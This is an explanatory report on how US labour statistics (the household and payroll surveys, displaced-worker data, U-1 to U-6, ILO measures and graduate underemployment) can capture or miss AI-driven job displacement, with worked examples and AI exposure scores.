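# Measuring AI-driven job displacement when unemployment is disguised or uncounted

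## Who counts as unemployed, and which jobs count as exposed to AI

AI-driven job displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does it. It can be a layoff, a job that an employer never offers, or fewer hours for someone who stays employed. The usual measure of job loss is the unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed) that is without work, available for work and has recently searched for it. The rate includes people who have been laid off if they keep searching, but not once they take a stopgap job or give up looking. It can entirely miss jobs that were never offered and cuts in hours.

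The US unemployment rate showed little sign of trouble in the autumn of 2026. It was 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Other evidence looked worse for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used the household survey that also produces the unemployment rate. They found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in those occupations had averaged 14% lower since the release of ChatGPT than in 2022. The fall was only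 just statistically significant, and the young people concerned may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to study.

November's figures show how the unemployment rate can fall while the job market weakens. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, concluded that the rate had fallen for the wrong reason. In October, 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.68 million, or 4.14%. If all 178,000 leavers had been unemployed people who stopped searching, and nobody had found work, the rate would have dropped to 4.04%, which rounds to the published figure. The real movements were certainly more mixed, and a change this small is within the survey's sampling error. Carl Weinberg, a forecaster quoted by Rainey, read the same report as a sign of an economy at or near full employment.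 The headline rate cannot settle the disagreement because it excludes everyone who has left the labour force, whatever their reason.

### How the household survey sorts a person

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS). Each month Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households, containing some 110,000 people of working age, and ask about a single week, usually the one that includes the 12th. A computer program assigns each person's employment status from the answers to a fixed series of questions, and interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets out the questions in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*.

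A copywriter whose agency dismissed her because a chatbot now drafts its copy may still count as employed. The survey interviewer asks whether anyone in her household has a business or a farm, then whether she did any work for pay or profit last week. If she did, she counts as employed, according to the BLS. There is no minimum number of hours, so an evening delivering meals is enough. She also counts as employed if she did no paid work but worked at least 15 hours unpaid in a business run by a relative she lives with. People who have a job but were away from it that week because of illness, holiday, a strike or bad weather count as employed too.

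If none of this applies, the interviewer asks whether she is on layoff. The survey counts people as on layoff only if their employer has given them a date to return or some indication that they will be back within six months. They count as unemployed without having to search for work. The copywriter's agency does not want her back, so she has to pass two further tests.

The interviewer applies two tests to decide whether a person without a job is unemployed. The first is whether they have looked for work in the last four weeks, and how. Only active methods count, such as contacting an employer, an agency or a friend, sending an application, or answering an advertisement. Reading job advertisements and attending a training course are passive methods. The second test is whether they could have started a job last week if offered one, and temporary illness is the only accepted excuse. A person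 who passes both tests is unemployed. A person who fails either is outside the labour force, and the interviewer then asks whether they want a job, why they have not been looking, whether they looked in the past 12 months and whether they could start. The BLS uses those answers to calculate the broader unemployment rates it publishes beside the headline one.

The same woman can therefore land in any of the three categories, depending on what she did:

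| What the copywriter did | Her status |
|---|---|
| Two hours of paid proofreading, plus twenty job applications | Employed |
| Worked at a new job from Monday to Wednesday, then lost it | Employed (part time for economic reasons) |
| No work; sent one application three weeks ago and could start now | Unemployed |
| No work; read job advertisements daily but applied for nothing | Outside the labour force |
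| No work; attended a retraining course and made no applications | Outside the labour force |
| No work; applied for posts, but cannot start until her course ends in June | Outside the labour force |
| No work; wants a job and could start, but last applied in spring and believes there is nothing for her | Outside the labour force (discouraged worker) |

The BLS defends such rules by saying that definitions must be specific and objective for the figures to be comparable from month to month. That is a fair defence, since a rate that depended on how people felt about their situation would be hard to use. But the rules also make AI's effects on employment harder to study. Interviewers do not ask employed people about job search, so the survey records the two hours of proofreading done by the woman in the first row of the table but not her twenty applications.

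### What the employer survey counts instead

November's loss of 6,000 jobs comes from a different source, the Current Employment Statistics survey. The BLS collects payroll records for this survey from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which hold roughly 26% of all non-farm payroll jobs. According to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly BLS release that reports both surveys, the household survey counts each person once, while the employer survey counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls appears twice. The employer survey also leaves out farm workers, people employed in private households, unpaid family workers and the self-employed whose businesses are unincorporated.

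When the copywriter is dismissed, the payroll count falls by one. If she then takes two part-time shop jobs, the count rises by two, leaving it one higher than before her dismissal. If she goes freelance instead, the payroll count stays one lower, but the household survey counts her as employed throughout. A gap between the two surveys can therefore reflect people moving into self-employment, though it has many other causes.

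The employer survey also lacks information on workers' occupation and age, which limits its use for AI research. The household survey has both, but its sample becomes small when researchers narrow it to a single occupation such as computer programming, as Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. She concludes that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labour market.

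### Disguised unemployment and uncounted joblessness

In 1936, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson gave a name to the idea that a person can have work and still be, in substance, unemployed. In her *Economic Journal* article "Disguised Unemployment", she argued that where there is no adequate unemployment benefit, dismissed workers cannot afford to do nothing. They sell matches in the street or dig potatoes on an allotment, and produce much less than they did in their old jobs. Robinson thought it natural to call these new occupations disguised unemployment, because the same fall in demand that creates open unemployment pushes workers into them. The split between open and disguised unemployment therefore depends partly on the benefit system, so two countries can lose the same number of good jobs and report very different unemployment rates.

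In the 1950s, W. Arthur Lewis and other development economists changed the term's meaning. They applied it to poor, crowded economies where family farms had more workers than they needed, so some could leave with little or no loss of output. Those workers counted as disguised unemployed whether or not they had lost a better job. Robinson's sense fits AI more closely, except that AI, rather than a general slump, displaces the workers. In this report, disguised unemployment means work that counts as employment but is a poor substitute for the job a person lost or could do, such as the copywriter's job delivering meals.

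Uncounted joblessness, by contrast, means having no job and wanting one, or having been pushed out of work, without meeting the official test for being unemployed. The copywriter on her retraining course is in this group, as is a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring. In October 2026, 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job, compared with 7.1 million who counted as unemployed, though most of the 6.0 million were outside the labour force for reasons unrelated to AI.

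People in disguised unemployment are counted as employed, so researchers can look for signs of it in hours, pay and occupation. Those signs are missing for people whose joblessness is uncounted, because they are classified as outside the labour force.

### Scoring occupations for AI exposure

Neither survey records whether AI took over a job. The household interviewers establish whether someone lost a job or quit, but not what happened to the tasks. Researchers therefore use information from outside the surveys to score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning the extent to which AI could do its tasks or is already doing them. They then check whether people in high-scoring occupations fare worse.

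*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) measures how exposed occupations are to large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT. It uses 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides occupations into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 each labelled the tasks by whether an LLM could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need additional software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. An occupation's score, β, is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2, with double weight for core tasks. The half weight for E2 is a judgement about how much credit to give software that someone still has to build. The average β was 0.30 with the human labels and 0.34 with GPT-4's.

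Massenkoff and McCrory base their measure, observed exposure, on how people use Claude. A task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 work-related uses in the sampled traffic and a β of 0.5 or more. Its score is then 0.5 plus half the share of its use that is automated. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) classes use as automated when someone hands Claude the task and takes the result with little or no further input. Use is complementary, which Anthropic calls "augmentation", when someone asks for a critique of a draft, an explanation, or help refining work over several turns. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by estimated working time.

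The example below shows the arithmetic for a simplified version of a market research analyst's job. The four tasks and their usage are invented, and each is a core task that takes a quarter of the working week.

| Task | Label | β | Use of Claude | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up findings | E1 | 1 | Frequent, 40% automated | 0.7 |
| Analysing responses with statistical software | E2 | 0.5 | Frequent, none automated | 0.5 |
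| Drawing sales figures from a client's database | E2 | 0.5 | Below the threshold | 0 |
| Running a focus group in person | E0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Whole occupation** | | **0.50** | | **0.30** |

The β of 0.50 matches the published 2023 score for the real occupation. Most of the gap between the two totals comes from the database task, which is rated feasible but doesn't appear in the traffic. Real cases of this kind are common. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it. Across computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put the feasible share of tasks at 94% and the observed share at 33%. The observed share is much higher in some individual occupations, such as computer programmers (75%) and data entry keyers (67%).

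Measuring exposure by observed use has two limits. One company's traffic does not include work that people do with other products, so a legal task may score zero only because lawyers prefer a specialised legal tool. And because of the second gate, a task that the 2023 raters thought impossible scores zero however often people use Claude for it. The newer measure therefore still depends on the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a hybrid score is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

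The scores also depend heavily on the rater and the date of the rating. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer models rate the tasks again using retrieved news and research, and adjusted the results towards observed Claude use. The score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. They also varied the credit given to E2 tasks in the original 2023 ratings. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. No data can establish which weighting is right. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a separate replication in which three recent models applied the original rubric and average exposure diverged 3.6-fold. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from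 Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) sensibly concludes that old scores are dated measurements of a moving frontier. A finding about "exposed workers" is more trustworthy if it holds when a different score is used.

### Why a high score does not show displacement

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would not measure job loss, because Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The effect on employment also depends on how much more of the product customers buy when it becomes cheaper, and on how easily AI can replace the remaining human work.

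Suppose AI halves the time an analyst needs for a report. Total hours fall by 25% if clients order 50% more reports, but rise by 50% if they order three times as many, and the exposure score is the same in both cases.

For the second, Steele and Cruz use a standard production function in which reports (Y) come from technology (A) and human work (H):

Y = (0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily human work and technology can replace each other. Suppose a firm uses 10 units of each to produce 10 reports, and then an upgrade makes the technology twice as effective. If the firm still wants only 10 reports, the formula implies that it needs about 6.7 units of human work when the two inputs are strong complements (ρ = −1) and about 1.8 when they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8). The same improvement in AI therefore removes about a third of the human work in an occupation where ρ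 is −1 and about four-fifths where ρ is 0.8.

There is some evidence that observed exposure is related to job prospects. Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with BLS employment projections and found that each additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth to 2034. They found no such relationship using β alone. The link is slight, however, and it is with projected rather than actual employment.

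To find displacement, researchers have to join the scores to records of what happened to people, so the CPS rules on who counts as unemployed affect what they find. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome, arguing that most harmful effects of AI should include a period in which displaced workers search for other work. This is reasonable for an experienced programmer, because the survey records their last occupation, which determines their exposure score. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that it works much less well for people at the start of their careers. Of the 7.1 million unemployed in October 2026, 778,000 were new entrants, who had never held a job and so had no occupation to score. A graduate who delays looking for work by enrolling in another degree is not counted as unemployed.

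## Tracing where displaced workers go

A person who loses her job to AI may look for another one. She may instead find a similar job, take a worse one, accept short hours or become self-employed, all of which count as employment. Or she may leave the labour force by returning to study, retiring, claiming a sickness benefit or not searching for work. People who never get a first job have much the same options, but no job loss to report.

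Displaced workers raise the headline unemployment rate noticeably only if they look for work. If they leave the labour force straight away, the rate rises very slightly, because the same number of unemployed people is divided by a smaller labour force. If they search for a while and then give up, the rate rises and then falls. A student who puts off looking for work does not change the rate, because he was never in the labour force.

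### What one million lost jobs would do to the headline rate

The October 2026 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show roughly the sizes involved. Suppose one million employed people lose their jobs and nothing else changes. The bottom row of the table divides them in the same proportions that a government survey found among experienced displaced workers in January 2026.

| Where the one million go | Unemployed (millions) | Labour force (millions) | Unemployment rate |
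|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 7.068 | 170.683 | 4.14% |
| All search for work | 8.068 | 170.683 | 4.73% |
| All find other work, of any kind | 7.068 | 170.683 | 4.14% |
| All leave the labour force | 7.068 | 169.683 | 4.17% |
| 66.1% find work, 18.3% search, 15.7% leave | 7.251 | 170.526 | 4.25% |

If every displaced worker searched for a job, the published unemployment rate would rise from 4.1% to 4.7%, a clearly visible increase. With the survey's shares, it would rise to 4.3%, no higher than it had been at times since March. Employment in the household survey would fall by about 339,000, roughly half the monthly change of 650,000 that the BLS requires for statistical significance. The employer survey can detect a change of about 122,000, so it would probably pick up the loss.

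This simple example treats the losses as happening all at once. The people in the survey had lost their jobs anywhere from a few weeks to three years earlier, and more of them would have been unemployed in the first months. The example also assumes that the 661,000 people who find work take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. If they take jobs that other applicants would have got, those applicants stay unemployed and the unemployment rate ends up above 4.25%. If AI leaves the economy with a million fewer jobs, a million more people must be either unemployed or outside the labour force. If they split between the two in the same proportions as the jobless people in the survey, the rate reaches about 4.5%.

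### The January 2026 displaced-worker survey

The shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). Every second January since 1984, CPS interviewers have asked people aged 20 and over extra questions about jobs they lost in the previous three calendar years. The Bureau's *Displaced Workers Technical Note* gives the wording for the 2024 round, which counts respondents as displaced if they lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was not enough work, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. The end of a seasonal job or the failure of a person's own business does not qualify. The survey excludes the self-employed, so a freelance illustrator whose clients switched to an image generator is not in it.

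None of the published questions mentions AI. A copywriter whose agency replaced her with a chatbot would probably say that her position was abolished, and so would someone who lost a job in a merger. In the latest results, 44.4% of the experienced workers gave that reason.

Between 2023 and 2025, 7.4 million people lost jobs in these ways, up from 6.3 million in 2021 to 2023. The BLS focuses on the 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years, whom it calls long-tenured. By January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were outside the labour force. The share with work fell with age, from 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 to 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those over 64.

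The three-year rule keeps most people at the start of their careers out of the main results. The BLS also publishes totals for displaced workers regardless of tenure, and the shares are similar (67.6% re-employed, 19.3% unemployed and 13.1% outside the labour force). Using them in the example would give a rate of 4.26%. But neither set of figures includes new entrants, such as graduates who can't find a first job, because both count only people who have lost a job.

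The share of long-tenured workers who found new jobs hardly changed from 65.7% in the previous survey. But among those who went from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, the share earning at least as much as before fell from about 62% to about 49% in two years. AI need not be the reason, since the earlier group had looked for work in the unusually tight labour market that followed the pandemic. Re-employment rates alone would not have shown this decline.

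The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* gives a rough idea of how many of the new jobs were worse. Of 1.94 million people who had lost full-time jobs and were working again, 197,000 were part-time employees and 369,000 had full-time jobs that paid at least 20% less, which together is 29% of the total. Another 152,000 were self-employed or unpaid workers in a family business. Some of these people may have wanted the change, but the headline rate does not distinguish any of them from people whose new jobs are as good as their old ones.

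The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker* shows that where displaced workers go also depends on the kind of work they lost. In professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and computer consulting, 31.0% of displaced workers were unemployed and 9.6% had left the labour force. Among displaced restaurant and bar workers, 8.1% were unemployed and 37.1% had left. The unemployment rate would reach 4.33% if the million people in the example behaved like the professional workers, but only 4.20% if they behaved like the restaurant workers. White-collar losses may therefore be somewhat easier to see in the headline rate than the average suggests.

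That pattern does not hold in every office industry. In information, which covers publishing, software and telecommunications, 76.8% of displaced workers had new jobs and only 8.1% were unemployed. The BLS withholds the shares for any group of fewer than 75,000 people, so the survey cannot be used to trace workers displaced from a small industry that AI has heavily affected.

### Where call-centre workers go

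Call centres are a useful case because chatbots do much of the same work as their staff. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier.

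In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who move end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Another 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (looking after existing business clients), or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. About two-fifths go elsewhere. These shares cover only people who moved, so they do not measure how many former agents have no work.

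Revelio attributes the decline to AI mainly because of its timing and a comparison with other office work. Call-centre headcount in middle-income countries grew in step with other administrative jobs until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. This pattern suggests that AI played a role, but it does not rule out other reasons for companies to cut support staff. By contrast, the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other business services, so it could grow even while the number of call-centre agents falls.

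### Hires minus separations

Surveys of displaced workers start from a job that someone lost. Employment can also fall with no rise in job losses, as the basic accounting makes plain:

change in employment = hires − separations

Separations are all departures from an employer, including quits, layoffs and retirements. Economists call changes in hires the hiring margin and changes in separations the separation margin. In June 2026, US employers recorded 5.3 million hires and the same number of separations, of which 3.2 million were quits and 1.8 million were layoffs and discharges. These figures are from the BLS turnover survey, as reproduced in Fed Prime Rate's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026).

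With flows this large, a small drop in hiring matters. If hires fell by 2% and separations stayed the same, employment would fall by about 106,000 a month without any extra layoffs. Quits alone amount to roughly 2% of employment each month, so an employer with average turnover that stopped replacing people who quit would shrink by about a fifth in a year.

Suppose the copywriter's agency wants to cut two posts. If it dismisses two people and both look for work, unemployment rises by two. Suppose instead that it waits for two copywriters to retire and does not replace them. One of the people it would have hired stays at university, and the other keeps her job in a café. Employment has again fallen by two, but nobody has become unemployed.

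The café also no longer has a vacancy. If an unemployed person would have filled it, that person keeps searching, so unemployment is higher than it would have been, though no higher than before. This is the main reason a fall in hiring is harder to see than layoffs. Layoffs visibly raise unemployment from one month to the next, whereas much of the effect of weak hiring is that unemployment doesn't fall when it otherwise would have, and some of the people affected are never counted as unemployed.

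### Which margin dominates

Whether AI reduces employment mainly through layoffs or through reduced hiring depends on the price of AI and on how much more customers buy as prices fall. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) explores this with a computer model in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The model has 300 people, 25 firms and stylised parameters, so its results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. People take time to find openings, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job.

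A firm in the model dismisses a person if a capable AI system is available and the saving over 12 periods is greater than the cost of firing:

(w − c) × 12 > F

Here w is the human wage, c is the running cost of the AI and F is the firing cost. With a wage of 1 and a firing cost of 2, an AI that costs 0.7 saves 3.6, which is more than the firing cost, so the firm dismisses the worker. If the AI costs 0.9, it saves only 1.2, so the firm keeps the worker.

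When AI costs 0.7, the market ends up with 12.2 fewer people in work than the same market without AI. Fofanah then raised the firing cost until dismissals stopped, and 5.0 jobs were still lost, so reduced hiring accounts for those and layoffs for the other 7.2. When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but 27.7 fewer people have jobs, entirely because AI systems fill openings that people would have filled. The loss is smaller with cheap AI because firms expand to 312 positions rather than 277, and people get some of the new ones. If demand responds less to price, reduced hiring accounts for most of the loss even when AI is cheap, at 13.0 of 21.6 jobs.

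Unemployment in the model rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 0.7 and by 9.2 points when it costs the same as a person. These increases are the lost jobs divided by 300, so everyone without a job counts as unemployed. In a real labour market, where people can study, retire or stop looking, the same fall in hiring would raise the headline rate by less.

Real data so far suggest that slower hiring matters more than job loss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists, combined CPS records with the GPT-4 version of the β exposure score. Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among workers with at least 75% of their tasks exposed, such as software developers and bookkeeping clerks, and by 0.4 points among those with less than half their tasks exposed. The gap arose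 mostly because unemployed people from the highly exposed occupations took longer to find work. The rate of job loss in those occupations rose only slightly more than in others. Moves between employers also fell most among highly exposed workers. The most exposed group makes up 4% of the labour force, so a 1.4-point rise in its unemployment adds less than 0.06 points to the national rate.

Ahn and Carollo also use a standard formula that links the unemployment rate to these monthly flows:

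u = s / (s + f)

In the formula, s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. For highly exposed workers in industries that often ask for AI skills, s averaged 0.7% and f averaged 22.9% between 2012 and 2026, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.0%. If f fell by a fifth, the rate would settle at 3.7%, the same as if s rose by a quarter. Weak hiring therefore raises the unemployment rate when people keep searching, because they stay unemployed for longer. But the formula has only two states, employed and unemployed, so it leaves out people who never start looking for work or who stop.

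Ahn and Carollo apply this formula to long-run trends in the flows and estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, which excludes the ups and downs of the business cycle, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since large language models were introduced. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. They also report that job finding recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026 among highly exposed workers in AI-adopting industries.

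Ahn and Carollo's main analysis leaves out movements into and out of the labour force because the CPS often has no occupation for people who are not working. Some unemployed people also have no occupation on record, and they accounted for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in the national unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. Almost all of these people were new entrants, and Ahn and Carollo had to give them the average exposure score of demographically similar people who had barely worked.

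## Measuring underemployment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes five other rates besides the headline unemployment rate. Unlike the headline rate, three of them count some people who have given up looking for work or who have fewer hours of work than they want.

### Computing U-1 to U-6

The six rates range from U-1, the narrowest, to U-6, the broadest, and U-3 is the headline rate. In the formulas below, U is the number of unemployed people and L is the labour force. M is the number of marginally attached people, who have no job, want one, could start, and looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. D is the number of discouraged workers, those within M who believe there is no job for them. P is the number of people employed part time for economic reasons, often called involuntary part-time workers. They want and could take full-time work but work under 35 hours a week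 because their employer cut their hours or they could not find full-time work.

| Rate | What it adds or selects | October 2026 (thousands) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | Only people unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 3,205 / 170,683 | 1.9% |
| U-2 | Only job losers and people whose temporary jobs ended | 3,166 / 170,683 | 1.9% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people: U / L | 7,068 / 170,683 | 4.1% |
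| U-4 | Discouraged workers: (U + D) / (L + D) | 7,516 / 171,131 | 4.4% |
| U-5 | All marginally attached people: (U + M) / (L + M) | 8,707 / 172,322 | 5.1% |
| U-6 | Involuntary part-time workers: (U + M + P) / (L + M) | 13,547 / 172,322 | 7.9% |

Marginally attached people are outside the labour force, so the formulas add them to both the numerator and the denominator. Involuntary part-time workers have jobs and are already in L, so the formulas add them only to the numerator. These part-time workers account for 2.8 of the 3.7 percentage points between U-3 and U-6.

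In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.868 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.505 million, which puts the unemployment rate (U-3) at 4.03%. Adding the 328,000 discouraged workers gives a U-4 of 4.2%. Including all marginally attached workers, about 1.5 million by the Bureau's rounded figure, gives a U-5 of about 4.9%. U-6 also includes involuntary part-time workers, whose number fell by 384,000 to 4.456 million, and was just under 7.5%. U-6 had been 7.6% in September, so the October rise and November fall roughly cancelled out, and a single month's change in it is weak evidence of anything.

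U-6 also has gaps. It includes the copywriter from the earlier examples if she works 20 hours a week in a shop and wants 40, but not if she delivers meals for 40 hours a week, even if that work is nothing like her old job. It also counts people rather than hours, so an analyst whose week falls from 40 hours to 32 adds as much to the rate as one who can find only five hours' work. A lawyer whose week falls from 60 hours to 40 adds nothing.

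### How the gap has moved since 2022

If AI were pushing people mainly into short hours, or into giving up looking for work, U-6 should have risen faster than the headline unemployment rate. The table below compares annual averages of the two rates. The figures up to 2025 come from FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's online database, with U-6 taken from *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force* and the headline rate from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*. The 2026 row combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) with the October release. The 2025 averages cover 11 months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.

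| Period | Headline rate (%) | U-6 (%) | Gap (points) | U-6 divided by headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.65 | 6.88 | 3.23 | 1.88 |
| 2023 | 3.63 | 6.88 | 3.25 | 1.89 |
| 2024 | 4.02 | 7.53 | 3.51 | 1.87 |
| 2025 | 4.29 | 7.99 | 3.70 | 1.86 |
| January to October 2026 | 4.23 | 7.93 | 3.70 | 1.87 |

The gap between U-6 and the headline unemployment rate widened by about half a point between 2022 and 2025 and then stopped growing. It reached 4.2 points in November 2025 and was down to about 3.4 a year later. But the ratio in the last column hardly moved, because U-6 rose in proportion to the headline rate, as it would in an ordinary softening of the job market. Nationally, there is no sign that hidden slack has grown faster than open unemployment.

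That does not rule out an effect in the occupations where AI is used most. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group is 4% of the labour force, or about 6.8 million people. If one in fifty of them went from full-time work to involuntary part-time work, U-6 would rise by 0.08 points, far less than its normal monthly change.

The reasons people give for working part time are a little more informative. In October, 3.25 million cited slack work or business conditions, and 1.27 million said they could find only a part-time job. A translator whose employer cuts her hours because software does the first draft would probably be counted in the first group, while one who loses her job and settles for part-time work in a café would be counted in the second. The first group accounted for all of October's increase, and the second had barely changed since August.

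A fall in involuntary part-time work can lower U-6 while hiring stays weak. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reported a decline of 8% over the month and 19% over the year. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Marketplace that employers seemed to be giving existing staff more hours instead of hiring, because it was faster and cheaper. Guy Berger, a labour economist whom Marketplace also interviewed, saw the fall as a sign that the labour market was improving. He expected employers to hire unemployed people once their existing staff could not work any more hours.

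Rates are safer than headcounts for comparisons over several years, because the Bureau updates its population estimates each January but does not revise earlier months. In the published figures, the labour force shrank by about a million in the year to November 2026. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, points to an experimental Bureau series that corrects for the update and shows the labour force growing by 337,000.

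### The international measures

Other countries often report four rates, LU1 to LU4, that follow a standard adopted in 2013 under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. These rates use two further groups, T and F. T is people in time-related underemployment, who work fewer hours than a national threshold, want more hours and are available to work them. F is the potential labour force, which includes people who want a job and are available but are not searching, and people who are searching but cannot start until a little later.

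LU1 = U / L

LU2 = (U + T) / L

LU3 = (U + F) / (L + F)

LU4 = (U + T + F) / (L + F)

LU1 is the ordinary unemployment rate. LU2, which has no American counterpart, is useful here because it adds workers with too few hours to the unemployed without also counting people who have stopped searching. With American involuntary part-time workers as a proxy for time-related underemployment (T), LU2 was 7.0% in October.

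LU4 is similar to U-6 but counts more people. A woman who wants a job and could start tomorrow, but last applied two years ago, is in F but not among the marginally attached. A cashier who works 15 hours a week and would like 25 can be in T, but U-6 excludes him because he does not want full-time work. In October the American potential labour force was between the 1.6 million marginally attached and the 6.0 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job. With involuntary part-time workers again used as a proxy for T, LU4 was therefore between 7.9% and 10.1%. Comparing one country's U-6 with another's LU4 can produce a difference of two percentage points from definitions alone.

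### Graduates in jobs that do not need a degree

None of these rates includes people who work enough hours but in jobs that do not use their training. The best-known American attempt to count them is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's quarterly series on recent graduates. It covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and classifies those with jobs as underemployed if their occupation typically does not require one.

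The classification rests on a questionnaire that asks what education a job requires. The questionnaire is part of O\*NET, the database that also supplies the tasks for AI exposure scores. In the 2014 article that set out the method, Jaison Abel, Richard Deitz and Yaqin Su counted an occupation as a college job if at least half of the respondents said that it needed a bachelor's degree. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates who work in any other occupation.

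The underemployment rate for recent graduates was 42.5% at the end of 2025, its highest since 2020. Quartz (2026) reported 41.5% for the first quarter of 2026, with 5.7% of recent graduates unemployed. In a later update, covered by the local news site Fingerlakes1 in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), unemployment had fallen to 5.2% but underemployment was back at 42.5%. Some graduates may have stopped searching and taken whatever work they could get, which would lower unemployment and raise underemployment. A one-point change in a survey-based rate for a narrow age group could also be noise.

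The level of underemployment among recent graduates is weak evidence of AI's effect, because roughly four in ten were underemployed long before ChatGPT. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the rate has risen slightly over three years but remains lower than it has been in the past.

The rate also lumps together very different jobs. Poleg, in *Recent Graduate Underemployment*, stresses that it measures the match between degrees and occupations, so underemployed graduates are not necessarily part-time, badly paid or serving food. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, considers the alarm overdone and argues that degrees still pay off. The New York Fed used to divide underemployed graduates by pay and skill, with separate series for "good non-college jobs" and "low-wage jobs", but it stopped updating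 them after the second quarter of 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The current figures therefore cannot show whether graduates who miss out on an analyst's job are becoming baristas or well-paid technicians.

The underemployment rate misses other people too. If a graduate cannot find a professional job and enrols in a master's degree without working, she is no longer counted in the numerator or the denominator. If she had been working as a barista, and so was counted as underemployed, the rate falls. A 45-year-old programmer who now works in a shop is too old for the recent-graduate series. And because the test applies to whole occupations, a junior lawyer whose work has shrunk to checking AI drafts is still counted as having a college job.

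### Functional unemployment

The True Rate of Unemployment, published by the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, counts people as functionally unemployed if they have no job and are looking for one, work part time but want full-time work, or earn a poverty wage. The Institute defines a poverty wage as less than $20,000 a year before tax, in 2020 dollars.

Ma (2026), in *The official jobless rate has been falling*, reported that the functional unemployment rate reached 24.9% in July, after four monthly increases totaling 1.3 points. The official unemployment rate fell from 4.3% to 4.1% over the same months. In July alone, functional unemployment rose 1.6 points to 31% among women and fell 0.9 points to 19.5% among men.

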